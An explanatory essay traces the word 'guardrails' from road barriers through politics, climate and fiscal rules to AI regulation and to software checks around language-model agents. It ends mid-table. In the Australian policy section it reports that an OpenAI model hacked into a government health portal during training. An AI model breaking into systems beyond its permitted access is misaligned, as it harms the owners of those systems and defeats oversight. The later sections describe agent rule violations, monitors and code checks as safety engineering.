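# "Guardrails" in talk about AI: where the word came from and what it means

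## From road barriers to the AI boom of 2023

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), "guardrails" are limits on what an AI system can do, or on how people may build and use one. The metaphor comes from the steel barrier beside a road, and writers had long used it in opinion pages and climate science before it was applied to AI. People now use the word in at least three ways when they talk about AI, and they rarely distinguish them. In "Congress should pass guardrails for AI," it means a law. In "The bank put guardrails on its chatbot," it means a piece of software. In "Experts worry that AI has no guardrails," it means a limit of some kind, but a reader can't tell which.

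Some terms will come up repeatedly, with these meanings:

- Guardrail, policy sense: a law, standard, condition or voluntary rule that limits how people make or use AI.
- Guardrail, engineering sense: software around a model that checks, blocks or changes its inputs, outputs or actions while it runs.
- Guardrail, journalistic sense: any limit on AI, legal or technical, whose kind the writer leaves unstated.
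- Large language model: an AI system that learns from text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT.
- Alignment: the degree to which a model's own aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend; also the work of bringing this about.
- Safeguard: any measure, technical or organisational, that people take to prevent or reduce harm.
- AI safety: the goal of avoiding harm from AI, and the field that works towards it.
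- Classifier: a program that sorts a text or action into categories such as "allowed" and "harmful".
- Bright-line rule: a rule that states exactly what it forbids or requires, with no case-by-case judgement.
- Management-based regulation: regulation that makes firms plan for, monitor and reduce their own risks instead of prescribing a design or result.

### The barrier on the road

*Guardrail 101*, a December 2014 primer from the U.S. Department of Transportation, describes the two working parts of a road guardrail. The face is the long stretch of rail beside the lane, and it redirects a car back towards the road. The end terminal covers the exposed tip. In a common type, a steel head absorbs energy from a head-on crash by sliding down the rail and flattening it until the car stops. A car that strikes the terminal at an angle may push it aside like a gate and pass behind the rail. Laboratories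 crash-test guardrails at 100 km/h (62 mph), and the rail may not work as well at higher speeds.

A guardrail is also an obstacle that vehicles can hit, so engineers install one only where hitting it is likely to do less harm than what lies behind it, such as a bridge pier or a ravine, as the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tells drivers in its brochure *Roadside Safety Hardware*. The National Academies quote a 1967 version of this rule, in which the state highway officials' association allowed guardrail only where leaving the road would be worse than striking the rail. Even well-placed guardrails kill people. By FHWA's figures, 302 people died in guardrail crashes in 2017, down from 568 in 1980.

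Engineers can make this comparison using the 0-to-10 severity scale in FHWA's *Barrier Guide for Low Volume and Low Speed Roads* (2005). An acceptable barrier scores about 4.9 at 100 km/h. A hazard that scores 5.0 or more is a candidate for shielding, and at 5.0 about 8 percent of crashes kill someone. But drivers will hit the barrier more often than they would have hit the hazard, because the barrier is longer and closer to traffic. A rail that is only slightly gentler than the boulder behind it could therefore easily make things worse. The guide recommends first considering whether to move the boulder or straighten the curve, and sometimes accepting the risk and putting up a marker.

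According to FHWA's *FAQs*, court rulings require a few US states to call a guardrail a "guiderail", on the grounds that it can guide a car but can't guard its occupants from every injury. FHWA also warns about rows of water-filled plastic units that look just like barriers. A car will go straight through them unless they have a steel frame, and FHWA wants each unit labeled with its real purpose.

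The word *guardrail* is older than the motor car. Merriam-Webster dates its first known use to 1860, but Dictionary.com puts the first record between 1825 and 1835. Neither entry quotes the early source for its date. Dictionary.com also lists a railway sense, an extra rail beside the track that prevents derailments or keeps derailed wagons on the roadbed.

### Self-restraint, then the norms of democracy

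In March 1993 *The Wall Street Journal* ran an unsigned editorial by Daniel Henninger titled "No Guardrails". It responded to Michael Frederick Griffin's killing of David Gunn, a Florida doctor who performed abortions. As Radley Balko recounted it for Fox News about ten years later, Henninger argued that educated Americans had thrown off old rules of conduct because they could bear the consequences, but people with less money and self-control could not. Henninger said society sets rules partly for the sake of these people, and he called those rules "guardrails".

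The metaphor doesn't quite fit here. Society's rules are outside the person, like a steel road barrier, but Henninger most missed the inner habit of holding back. He made this explicit in 2012, when he asked elites to rediscover "the protective virtues of self-control and self-restraint" (quoted in Matthew Hennessey's *No Guardrails*, 2023).

Balko, a libertarian, thought conservatives used the idea selectively. William Bennett, who wrote best-sellers about virtue, turned out to have wagered as much as $8 million on slot machines and video poker over ten years. Several conservative writers excused him because he could afford it, which was the same excuse the editorial had condemned. Balko's criticism is fair, and it exposes a weakness in this use of "guardrails". Nobody had written down what the limits were, so commentators could change them for a friend.

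David Frum's 2016 essay for *The Atlantic*, *The Seven Broken Guardrails of Democracy*, took the image directly from Henninger's editorial and applied it to Donald Trump. Henninger had worried about marginal people who didn't understand the rules, while Frum worried about a presidential candidate and the voters, donors and politicians who knew what he was like and backed him anyway. Frum used "guardrails" to mean the norms that protect the republic. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt gave this sense an academic treatment in *How Democracies Die* (2018). They named two unwritten norms as democracy's guardrails: mutual toleration, which means accepting one's rivals as legitimate, and institutional forbearance, which means not using every legal power to the full.

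By the election of 2020 the phrase was a cliché. The Informer Post, a newsletter, mocked it with a list of thirteen quotations, nearly all from October and November of that year. Barack Obama appears twice, once on the boundaries of acceptable political talk. Laurence Tribe and Joseph Grodin use the word for constitutional structures, namely the separation of powers and an independent judiciary. The newsletter also quotes Richard Stengel, who in 2019 had wanted "new guardrails" on speech that incites hatred, by which he meant something like a statute. A satirist's selection can't measure how common the word was, but it does show American political writers using it for a norm, an institution and a law before most of them had any reason to write about chatbots.

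### The climate guard rail

Climate researchers meanwhile gave the word its most exact meaning so far. The German Advisory Council on Global Change, known by its German initials WBGU, is a panel of natural and social scientists that advises the German government. In *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement adopted that February for the first UN climate conference, in Berlin, the panel proposed a "window" of tolerable climates. The German term for the edges of such a window is *Leitplanken*, the ordinary word for crash barriers. In a later press text, the WBGU defined "planetary guardrails" as quantifiable damage limits that, if crossed, would have intolerable consequences now or in the future, which even large benefits elsewhere could not make up for.

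Road engineers install a guardrail after weighing one possible crash against another, but the last condition in the WBGU's definition excludes certain damages from any such weighing.

*The Tolerable Windows Approach* (Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, 1999) set out the method and its mathematics. Many climate studies assume some emissions and then calculate the warming. Petschel-Held and colleagues worked backwards, first fixing the climates that people could tolerate, which they called a set of guardrails, and then calculating which emissions would keep the world inside them.

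They used two limits. For the temperature cap they took the warmest global average of the recent ice-age cycles, 16.1 °C, and added half a degree to get 16.6 °C. The pre-industrial average was 14.6 °C, so the cap allows 2 °C of warming. The speed limit was 0.2 °C per decade, and it tightens near the cap, because they assumed that societies and ecosystems adapt less well as the climate gets hotter. Within the last degree the permitted rate is

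0.2 × √(16.6 − T) °C per decade,

where T is the current global temperature in °C. A quarter of a degree below the cap the permitted rate has halved to 0.1 °C per decade, and at the cap it is zero.

The guardrails allow every emissions path that stays within both limits and exclude all others. In 1995 the world was about 0.7 °C above the pre-industrial level. If emissions then cause a steady 0.1 °C of warming per decade for a century, the total reaches 1.7 °C, and the path is allowed as long as warming tapers off afterwards. A path with half that rate of warming is also allowed, but the guardrails do not rank it higher. If the world instead warms by 0.3 °C per decade for thirty years and then stops, it ends at 1.6 °C. That is cooler than on the first path, but the path is forbidden because it exceeds the limit on the rate of warming.

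In Petschel-Held and colleagues' simple model, a permanent 2 °C corresponds to a carbon dioxide concentration of 429 parts per million and total emissions of 1,975 billion tonnes of carbon. People had emitted 426 billion tonnes by 1995, which left about 1,550 billion for the future. The researchers compared this with some 3,500 billion tonnes in the world's fossil fuel resources. With the speed limit in force and a smooth emissions curve, people could emit at most 370 billion tonnes by 2050 and 585 billion by 2100.

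Petschel-Held and colleagues also asked which path would let humanity burn the most carbon without leaving the window. The answer was to emit as much as possible until the climate reached the boundary, starting with a sudden burst of nearly 125 billion tonnes, and then to stay on the boundary. They acknowledged that no real economy could do this, and that the only remedy was to add further constraints, such as a gradual transition. Guardrails on their own allow any path between them, including one that runs along the boundary.

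The authors acknowledged that setting thresholds takes political judgement as well as science. They based the speed limit of 0.2 °C per decade on an expert guess that a society could bear damage of roughly 4 to 5 percent of national income, and for comparison they pointed to the sums that West Germany was sending east each year after reunification. Graßl, Kokott and colleagues (2003) kept both limits in a later WBGU report, *Climate Protection Strategies for the 21st Century*, and called them a "climate guard rail". They conceded that science could not yet derive such limits strictly from the impacts to be avoided, and that the case for 0.2 °C per decade was weaker than the case for 2 °C. They also expected substantial damage below 2 °C, so staying within the guard rail would not guarantee safety.

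Economists have a deeper objection, which Petschel-Held and colleagues largely grant. For someone who weighs costs against benefits, a hard limit makes sense only if damage rises sharply just past it. Otherwise 2.01 °C is barely worse than 1.99 °C, and a large enough gain elsewhere ought to justify the difference. They replied by pointing to how governments behave. Countries settled on an acceptable limit for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and kept to it, without first calculating an optimum. That seems right as a description of treaty-making, though it doesn't show that any particular limit is in the right place.

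By 2007 the method was standard enough for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, to give it its own heading, *Guardrail analysis* (2007). Unlike a road barrier, the climate guardrail could not physically stop a country from crossing it. In 2003 Graßl and colleagues were still urging governments to adopt the window as a common goal.

### Two kinds of fiscal guardrail

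In 2017, after years of deficits, Connecticut's legislature adopted or rewrote a group of budget controls that supporters dubbed "fiscal guardrails". Pinho (2025) describes each one in *Connecticut's Fiscal Guardrails*, a briefing for the state legislature, and nearly all include a specific figure. Spending may grow no faster than personal income or inflation, whichever is higher. Lawmakers may budget only 98.75 percent of the revenue they expect. When revenue from certain unpredictable taxes exceeds a threshold, $4.73 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, the excess goes into a reserve fund.

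A contract known in Connecticut as the "bond lock" protects these laws. When the state sold certain bonds, it promised the buyers that it would not loosen the laws for a period of years. To change them, the state must either protect the bondholders in some other way or meet three conditions: the governor declares an emergency or extraordinary circumstances, three-fifths of each house agrees, and the change ends with the current fiscal year. In November 2025 the governor made such a declaration so that the state could move $500 million into its reserve, above the legal ceiling, and spend it to offset federal cuts.

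A precise threshold can still be poorly chosen. The Connecticut Mirror's *A question of volatility* found that lawmakers set the original threshold for unpredictable taxes, $3.15 billion, in a hurried negotiation by asking how much those taxes had raised the year before. That year's revenue had been weak, about $640 million below the fifteen-year average after inflation. The rule was supposed to capture windfalls in good years and nothing in bad ones, but it captured at least $530 million in each of its first six years. Governor Ned Lamont credits the controls with ending a permanent fiscal crisis. Critics blame them for underfunding universities and social services, and the *Mirror* headed its series with the question of whether they were guardrails or a straitjacket. This is similar to the highway engineer's question of whether hitting the rail does more harm than hitting what lies behind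 it.

Canada's "fiscal guardrails" of 2020 have little in common with Connecticut's beyond the name. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the federal government planned a stimulus of $70 billion to $100 billion over three years and needed a way to decide when to end it. In the Government of Canada's *A prudent fiscal plan*, the guardrails are indicators that ministers would watch: the employment rate, total hours worked and the level of unemployment. The plan calls them "data-driven triggers" but sets no threshold for any of them, because nobody knew how long the pandemic would last and ministers didn't want a rigid calendar. Without thresholds, the indicators are more like gauges on a dashboard than barriers, since a finance minister could keep spending after all three had recovered without crossing any set limit.

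### Finance, then AI

Financial regulators use the word mostly for rules on new products. In July 2022 Lael Brainard, then vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued that strong regulatory guardrails would help investors and developers build a sturdier digital financial system. On that view, guardrails provide confidence as well as safety. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, were still using the word in speeches in 2025.

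People applied the word to AI well before ChatGPT. In 2018 *WIRED* wrote about technology companies putting ethical guard rails around AI, and the technology news site SiliconANGLE also used the word about AI that year. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* did so in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 the software company's sense and the senator's sense appeared within a few months of each other. The chip maker Nvidia released a toolkit named NeMo Guardrails in April, and by June Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, was calling for guardrails in law. People also kept using the older senses. In October 2023 Hennessey wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that guardrails were missing from the Senate dress code and from the prosecution of shoplifters, without mentioning AI.

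These examples show that the word was in use for AI by 2018 and that both engineers and legislators were using it by the middle of 2023. Measuring how steeply its use rose, and how much of the rise was due to AI, would require counting its appearances over time in a news archive or the *Congressional Record*.

Merriam-Webster's entry for the word offers a small piece of evidence about how people were using it by May 2026. The definition covers only a physical railing. Below it, software collects recent sentences from the press, and on one day that month all four used the word figuratively. One was about police use of facial recognition, another about the electricity that data centres consume, and a third about proposals that "could serve as guardrails to the technology".

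## Guardrails as laws and official standards

When politicians call for guardrails on AI, listeners can tell that they want limits but learn very little about which ones. Senator Chuck Schumer called for "government-imposed guardrails" at a *Washington Post* event in October 2023. In February 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren warned a hearing that "without significant guardrails in place" algorithms would accelerate existing problems. She was criticising Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) quotes both senators as users of a term that people now apply to virtually any proposal for governing AI.

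If Schumer had not said "government-imposed", he could have meant rules that companies write for themselves, or a software filter. Warren's word "significant" doesn't specify what kind of guardrails she meant. Her phrase could mean a ban on using an algorithm to refuse care, or a yearly audit of the algorithm.

That vagueness helps people build coalitions. *AI is Like…*, a literature review of metaphors in AI policy, describes how a broad term such as "ethical AI" can let people with different aims back the same programme without agreeing on the theory behind it. "Guardrails" probably works the same way. A senator who wants a licensing agency and one who wants a voluntary code can both ask for guardrails, and they may not notice the disagreement until someone drafts a bill.

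The word also sounds moderate, because a guardrail implies that the road will stay open. California adopted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. The Office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), credited it with installing "commonsense guardrails". Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, quotes the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, using the same phrase. The governor's office and Wiener also promised support for innovation. The bill had been through a year of hard negotiation, and Congress could still override state laws of this kind, so its defenders had good reason to choose a phrase that makes opposition sound unreasonable.

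### From bans to conditions on public money

The strictest rules called guardrails are bans. In 2023 Italy's data protection regulators temporarily banned ChatGPT. Coglianese and Crum class this as a guardrail, though they add that a roadblock might be a better comparison. They also count as guardrails the narrower bans in the European Union's AI Act, such as the one on "social scoring" (rating people by their behaviour) by governments.

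Other rules require a result and leave the method open. A regulator can hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same performance test as any other brake and let the manufacturer write the software however it likes.

The US CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, has guardrails as exact as Connecticut's budget controls. They matter to AI because developers train and run their models on advanced chips. They bind only companies that take the subsidy. The U.S. Department of Commerce set out the details in September 2023 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails*. A recipient may not spend the subsidy on a factory outside the United States. For ten years after the award, it may not materially expand its production of advanced chips in a "foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. The department set the limit at 5 percent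 of a plant's capacity. For older types of chip, new cleanrooms or production lines may add up to 10 percent. The rule also restricts joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign organisations. If a company breaks these terms, the department can take back the entire award.

For example, a company whose advanced plant in China can process 100,000 silicon wafers a month may build an extension that adds 5,000, but one that adds 6,000 would put the whole subsidy at risk. Ordinary equipment upgrades don't count toward the limit. Both the company and the government can calculate whether a planned expansion complies.

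The rule was exact, but three months later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the subsidy programme, amended the definition of "material expansion" in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023).

California's "commonsense guardrails" are different. SB 53 applies to certain developers of large frontier models, the most advanced ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law's core as duties to disclose and report, with protection for whistleblowers. Companies must publish documents about their safety practices, including how they have tested their models for dangerous capabilities, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. They must also report severe incidents to the authorities, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties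 against those that don't comply. These duties might improve safety, but none of them stops a company from building a particular model in the way a guardrail stops a car from leaving the road.

### Australia drops the word and returns to the rules

In September 2024, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), with ten numbered guardrails that organisations developing or using AI could choose to follow. The same month, it issued a *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), because the government had already concluded that voluntary commitments would not prevent harm. AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) quotes Ed Husic, the industry minister, as saying that people wanted protections "if things go off the rails".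 His phrase refers to trains, which suggests that by then people hardly thought of roads when they talked about guardrails.

The mandatory guardrails would have bound the developers of high-risk systems and their "deployers", meaning organisations that supply or use a system to provide a product or service. People receiving the product or service would have had no new duties. The guardrails would also have covered general-purpose models. Nearly all ten were procedures. An organisation would have had to name who was accountable, test its system before release and monitor it afterwards, make human intervention possible, tell people when AI was involved in decisions about them, and give them a way to challenge the outcome.

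Guardrail 2 would require a company to run a risk management process. The company would identify risks to people and communities, apply measures against them, and keep checking whether the measures worked and whether new risks had appeared. The measures had to be proportionate to the severity and likelihood of each risk, and some risks might call for not deploying the system at all. The paper also contained a few fixed prohibitions, such as one on training data that includes child sexual abuse material. The department had not settled the penalties for a breach, since it was still asking whether to amend existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law or write a single AI Act.

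The Australian Government did none of these. In October 2025 its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six "essential practices". That December the National AI Plan confirmed that there would be no mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal". The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, relies on existing laws and does not use the word "guardrails".

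The new position lasted about seven months. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised AI standards backed by legislation, which the government expected to introduce in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The trade publication GovTech Review soon used the old word again, describing the plan as "AI policy guardrails" in *Government's AI safety priorities announced*.

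It then emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked into a government health statistics portal in June, during training. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

On 10 November Albanese announced binding rules for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments among the duties. A new regulator will be able to enforce significant penalties, and the government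 accepted a review's recommendation to consider criminal penalties for the worst cases.

Compulsory risk assessment is therefore back, for a narrower group of companies. But The Straits Times and Xinhua both call the new measures "safeguards". Someone who searched for "guardrails" to follow Australian policy would find the plan the government abandoned and could easily miss its replacement.

### The argument for leashes

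Coglianese and Crum, a law professor and a computer scientist, think the metaphor points regulators towards the wrong kind of rule. A road guardrail keeps vehicles on a course that someone chose beforehand. Its closest legal equivalent, they argue, is a bright-line rule, which for them includes required levels of performance as well as bans.

To write such a rule well, a regulator has to know in advance how AI will develop and be used, which nobody does. One program looks for skin cancer and another recommends films, while a large language model can draft text, write code and do research for any user. Even two models built for the same job can differ in their structure and training data, and small changes in training can cause large swings in performance. Companies also keep changing their systems after release. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued over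 1,000 risks from AI. Regulators usually know less about a system than its developers do, so they are badly placed to write a separate rule for each risk.

Their best example is a ban on using race as a variable. A bank might delete race from its loan records and train a model on its past decisions. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode carries much of the same information. If the bank's staff used to turn down Black applicants unfairly, the model can learn to turn down applicants from the postcodes where they live. The discrimination then continues even though the bank has obeyed the rule. The ban may even make things worse if it also keeps developers from using racial data in their tests, because they then can't find the problem by comparing approval rates between groups.

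Coglianese and Crum also worry that the word "guardrail" suggests managers and engineers can relax once a rule is on the books, because a rail, once installed, protects people without anyone attending to it. They prefer the image of a leash, which lets a dog explore but only while a person holds the other end.

In law, the leash stands for management-based regulation. Each company would have to document what its system is for and how it could fail, test it (including by deliberately attacking it), fix any problems and repeat the process. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records. A regulator might tighten the leash on a system with a bad history by demanding more frequent monitoring or insisting on approving the company's plan. The comparison with a dog also helps to separate three failures that need different remedies. An owner may have trained the dog to bite, trained it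 badly, or trained it well and found that it still won't obey.

Coglianese and Crum point out that toxic air pollution fell in US states that made companies plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illness fell after food producers had to adopt safety plans. These results are encouraging for AI, but scientists understand how contaminated food makes people ill much better than they understand how a language model goes wrong.

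Coglianese and Crum make a strong case against relying mainly on bright-line rules for AI, but a much weaker one against the word "guardrails", because officials so often use it for exactly what the article recommends. The year before the article appeared, the Australian government published guardrails that required risk management (Guardrail 2), monitoring after release (Guardrail 4) and human oversight (Guardrail 5), all of which are leashes in Coglianese and Crum's sense.

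Coglianese and Crum argue that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI are largely leashes, and that people often mislabel such policies as guardrails. But if they are right, many of the policymakers who say "guardrails" already favour flexible oversight and don't need to be persuaded of it.

The image may still mislead people. *AI is Like…* cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended more law-and-order measures than those who read about it as a "virus". The metaphor shifted opinion but didn't reverse it, since a majority of the "virus" group still preferred law and order. The Australian officials called their ten rules "guardrails", but the rules consist almost entirely of procedures.

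The comparison is also slightly unfair to guardrails, because a driver beside one still has to steer. And a person holding a leash can look away, as one of Coglianese and Crum's cases shows. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not settle on what she was. The person whose job was to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night, but the car already had a human supervisor, and she did not prevent the crash.

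### What a fixed line does better

A bright-line rule gives a company certainty. Before building an extension, a chipmaker can work out whether the CHIPS rule allows it. Under Guardrail 2, by contrast, a hospital buying a diagnostic system would have had to decide for itself which precautions were proportionate, and it might have learned only after an accident that the regulator disagreed.

Fixed rules are also easier to enforce. An inspector who finds forbidden images in a training set has found a breach, but one who reads a risk management plan has to judge whether the company means it. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that without auditing, firms may "go through the motions". The company writing the plan also usually profits if it finds its own risks acceptable, and a fixed rule leaves it less room to persuade itself that they are.

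The postcode example shows that a ban on an input can fail, but other fixed rules could still work. A cap on the gap in approval rates between racial groups would catch the bank's model whichever variables it had used. Someone would have to set the cap, and Connecticut's hurried revenue threshold shows how that can go wrong. Coglianese and Crum object that the outputs of AI are often too numerous or too hard to define for tests like this, though they accept performance tests for narrow, well-defined tasks. Their objection seems right for a general chatbot but much less so for a model that only approves or rejects loans.

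They would even allow some fixed rules for chatbots, such as requiring a model to give crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm themselves. So the disagreement is mostly about proportion, and much depends on whether a regulator can name the harm in advance. Australia's regulator can do that for late reporting. Its planned standards call for "rapid" notice of incidents, but after OpenAI took until September to report a break-in from June, a deadline in hours would leave less room for dispute.

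## Guardrails as software around a model

In the engineering sense, a guardrail is software that handles requests to a chatbot one at a time, while the customer waits for an answer, unlike a law, which constrains the company that runs the chatbot.

Researchers define guardrails differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines them as mechanisms that verify an AI's outputs before those outputs can affect the world, which leaves out checks on what users type. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes them as programmable rules that sit between the user and the model, and includes the written instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Neither definition covers training the model to behave differently, though some people call that a guardrail too.

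### Website experiments and cloud accounts

Software companies were using the word "guardrail" years before they applied it to chatbots. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes "guardrail metrics" at Microsoft, which tests a new feature by comparing randomly chosen users who get it with users who have the old version. The team judges the feature's success by a handful of measurements. Guardrail metrics are other measurements that the team doesn't expect to improve but doesn't want to harm much, such as the time a Bing page takes to load. The team accepts the slight slowdown that most new features cause, but a large one will generally stop the release.

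These alarms can be false. One team changed the MSN homepage so that links opened in a new browser tab, and its average load time rose by 8.32 percent even though no page had become slower. Users had previously pressed the back button to return to the homepage, which reloaded quickly from the browser's stored copy. With the new tab they no longer needed to, so those quick loads disappeared from the average.

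*Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* (2020), a chapter in a textbook on such experiments, adds a type of guardrail metric that protects the experiment itself. If a test should divide users equally but one group is clearly larger, something has gone wrong with the sampling and the results are probably worthless. Both types of metric only warn people, who then decide what to do.

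In June 2019 AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, launched Control Tower, a service for managing a company's many cloud accounts, with a set of guardrails that it described as "clearly defined rules" (AWS 2019). AWS (2021) divided them into preventative guardrails, which can block actions, and detective ones, which can report problems such as stored files that anyone on the internet can read. The preventative guardrails deliberately let administrators of the main account do things that the rules forbid others to do, so that a company doesn't lock itself out.

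Amazon then phased out the word in favor of "controls". By September 2022, AWS (2022) was writing of "controls, also known as guardrails". AWS explains in its documentation that it changed the term to match the rest of the industry and its own other services. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, and AI companies soon adopted the term "guardrails".

### The products of 2023 and after

Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library, appeared in early 2023. Developers use it to specify what a model's output should look like and to check each answer against that specification. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails followed in April. Shi and colleagues say it can be used to keep a conversation on certain topics, prevent misinformation and inappropriate content, and stop the model from running malicious code or calling outside programs in risky ways. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December, is itself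 a language model, trained to judge whether a user's prompt or another model's answer falls into one of a list of harmful categories.

These products had little in common technically. Checking that an answer contains a valid date takes ordinary programming, while judging whether an answer encourages violence needs something like a second AI.

Current products cover more of the system. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) lists five kinds of "rail" in NeMo Guardrails, which apply to inputs, dialogue, retrieved documents, actions and outputs. Meta now also runs LlamaFirewall, which combines a detector for attempts to get round a model's restrictions, a monitor that inspects the reasoning of an agent (a model that can use tools, such as a booking system, as well as write text), and a scanner for insecure code. Sohail and Haider call all of this "content guardrails",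 because it mostly concerns what a model writes. They argue that companies also need strict control over what happens when a model tries to change their records.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a booking and refund the fare. The airline is invented, but many of the checks in this example come from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study.

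An input check screens the message first. The check is often a classifier that scores the message for harmfulness. If the score is too high, the customer gets a refusal and the model never receives the message.

If the message passes, the software combines it with the system prompt, which contains the airline's standing instructions to the model. One instruction might be that the agent can't cancel a trip once the customer has flown any part of it. The software may also retrieve documents, such as the fare rules and the customer's booking, and a filter at this point can keep other passengers' records from reaching the model.

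The model then produces either a message for the customer or a request to use the tool that cancels tickets. A format check rejects anything else. An output check scans any message for harmful content or private data before the customer sees it.

The cancellation needs separate permission because a wrong cancellation does more damage than a badly worded reply. The airline's code can refuse to run any tool until the customer has logged in, and it can verify that the ticket belongs to that customer. It can also display a fixed confirmation question rather than rely on the model to ask. After the cancellation, the code can fill in a standard notice of what it cancelled instead of letting the model describe it.

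In Sohail and Haider's tests of a business system, two errors got past every permission check. The user had the right to make the change and the request was well formed, but the model had picked the wrong record. The same could happen to a customer with two bookings, and only the confirmation question would catch it.

### Rules in code

The ownership check compares the customer's identity with the name on the ticket, and it gives the same result every time. Classifiers and written instructions don't always work. For example, the system prompt may forbid the agent from cancelling a trip after the first flight, and the model will usually comply. Hong and colleagues call guardrails like the ownership check "symbolic" and those that rely on a second model's judgement "neural".

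They suspected that researchers were neglecting the symbolic kind, so they reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of agents. In 61 percent, the agent received no safety rules, and its designers expected it to act safely without them. Another 24 percent gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only five stated general rules that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions, and all five were for agents with a narrow job.

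Hong and colleagues then took the rules from two of these benchmarks, one for an airline agent and one for a voice assistant in a car. For a third benchmark, on medical records, they had language models write the rules. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules that applied, or 74 percent. The share was much higher for the car assistant (17 of 18) than for medical records (34 of 57). Only five of the 93 needed more than simple checks and fixed messages.

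In the last part of the study, agents worked through the benchmarks' tasks with and without the code checks. They had the full rules in their prompts either way. Without the checks, OpenAI's GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable rule in 52 percent of 50 airline tasks. The newer GPT-5 did so in 20 percent, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had in another 10 percent. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which would probably do better, but an airline that handles thousands of cancellations a day would need a rate very close to zero.

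With the checks in place the rate was zero, because the code rejected every call that broke one of these rules. The agents also didn't get worse at their work. GPT-5 completed 72 percent of the car tasks with the checks and 59 percent without them, and its success rate on the medical tasks rose from 59 to 67 percent. Both models also did slightly better on the airline tasks, but those gains could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining what it did wrong and can then try something else. Sohail and Haider saw a similar pattern in a much smaller test of their own product, where the agent completed 23 of 25 tasks with all its safety layers on and 17 with some of them off.

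About a quarter of the rules were hard to write as code. Some were about tone, and others prohibited the agent from making things up. Under one airline rule, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a programmer could enforce this by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But then a customer who asks for "some money back for the delay" would get nothing. Lawmakers who want bright-line rules have the same difficulty, because a rule made precise enough to enforce automatically may no longer do what they intended.

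### Where to set the limit

For harms that nobody can list in advance, a guardrail has to estimate. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One of its uses would be to guard other AI systems by a simple rule:

block the action if *p* > *t*,

where *p* is the estimated probability that the action causes harm and *t* is a limit that people set beforehand. With a limit of 1 percent, an action with an estimated risk of 0.4 percent goes ahead and one with 3 percent does not.

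"Harm" is vague, so the guard would first work out the plausible readings of a safety instruction, then estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them. It would also reject questions that assume something almost impossible. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so when B is almost impossible, a tiny error in either number can produce almost any answer. Bengio and colleagues add that the guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards. In the short term, they would adapt existing language models, which they admit are not perfectly reliable.

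Even with perfect estimates, a limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes 100 independent actions, each with a 0.9 percent chance of harm, all of them pass the 1 percent limit. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60 percent. To control the total, an operator needs a stricter limit for agents that take many actions, or a limit on the risk of the whole task.

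Most guardrails in use today are classifiers with a threshold of this kind, and their results depend heavily on how rare harmful requests are. For example, a hypothetical service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through |
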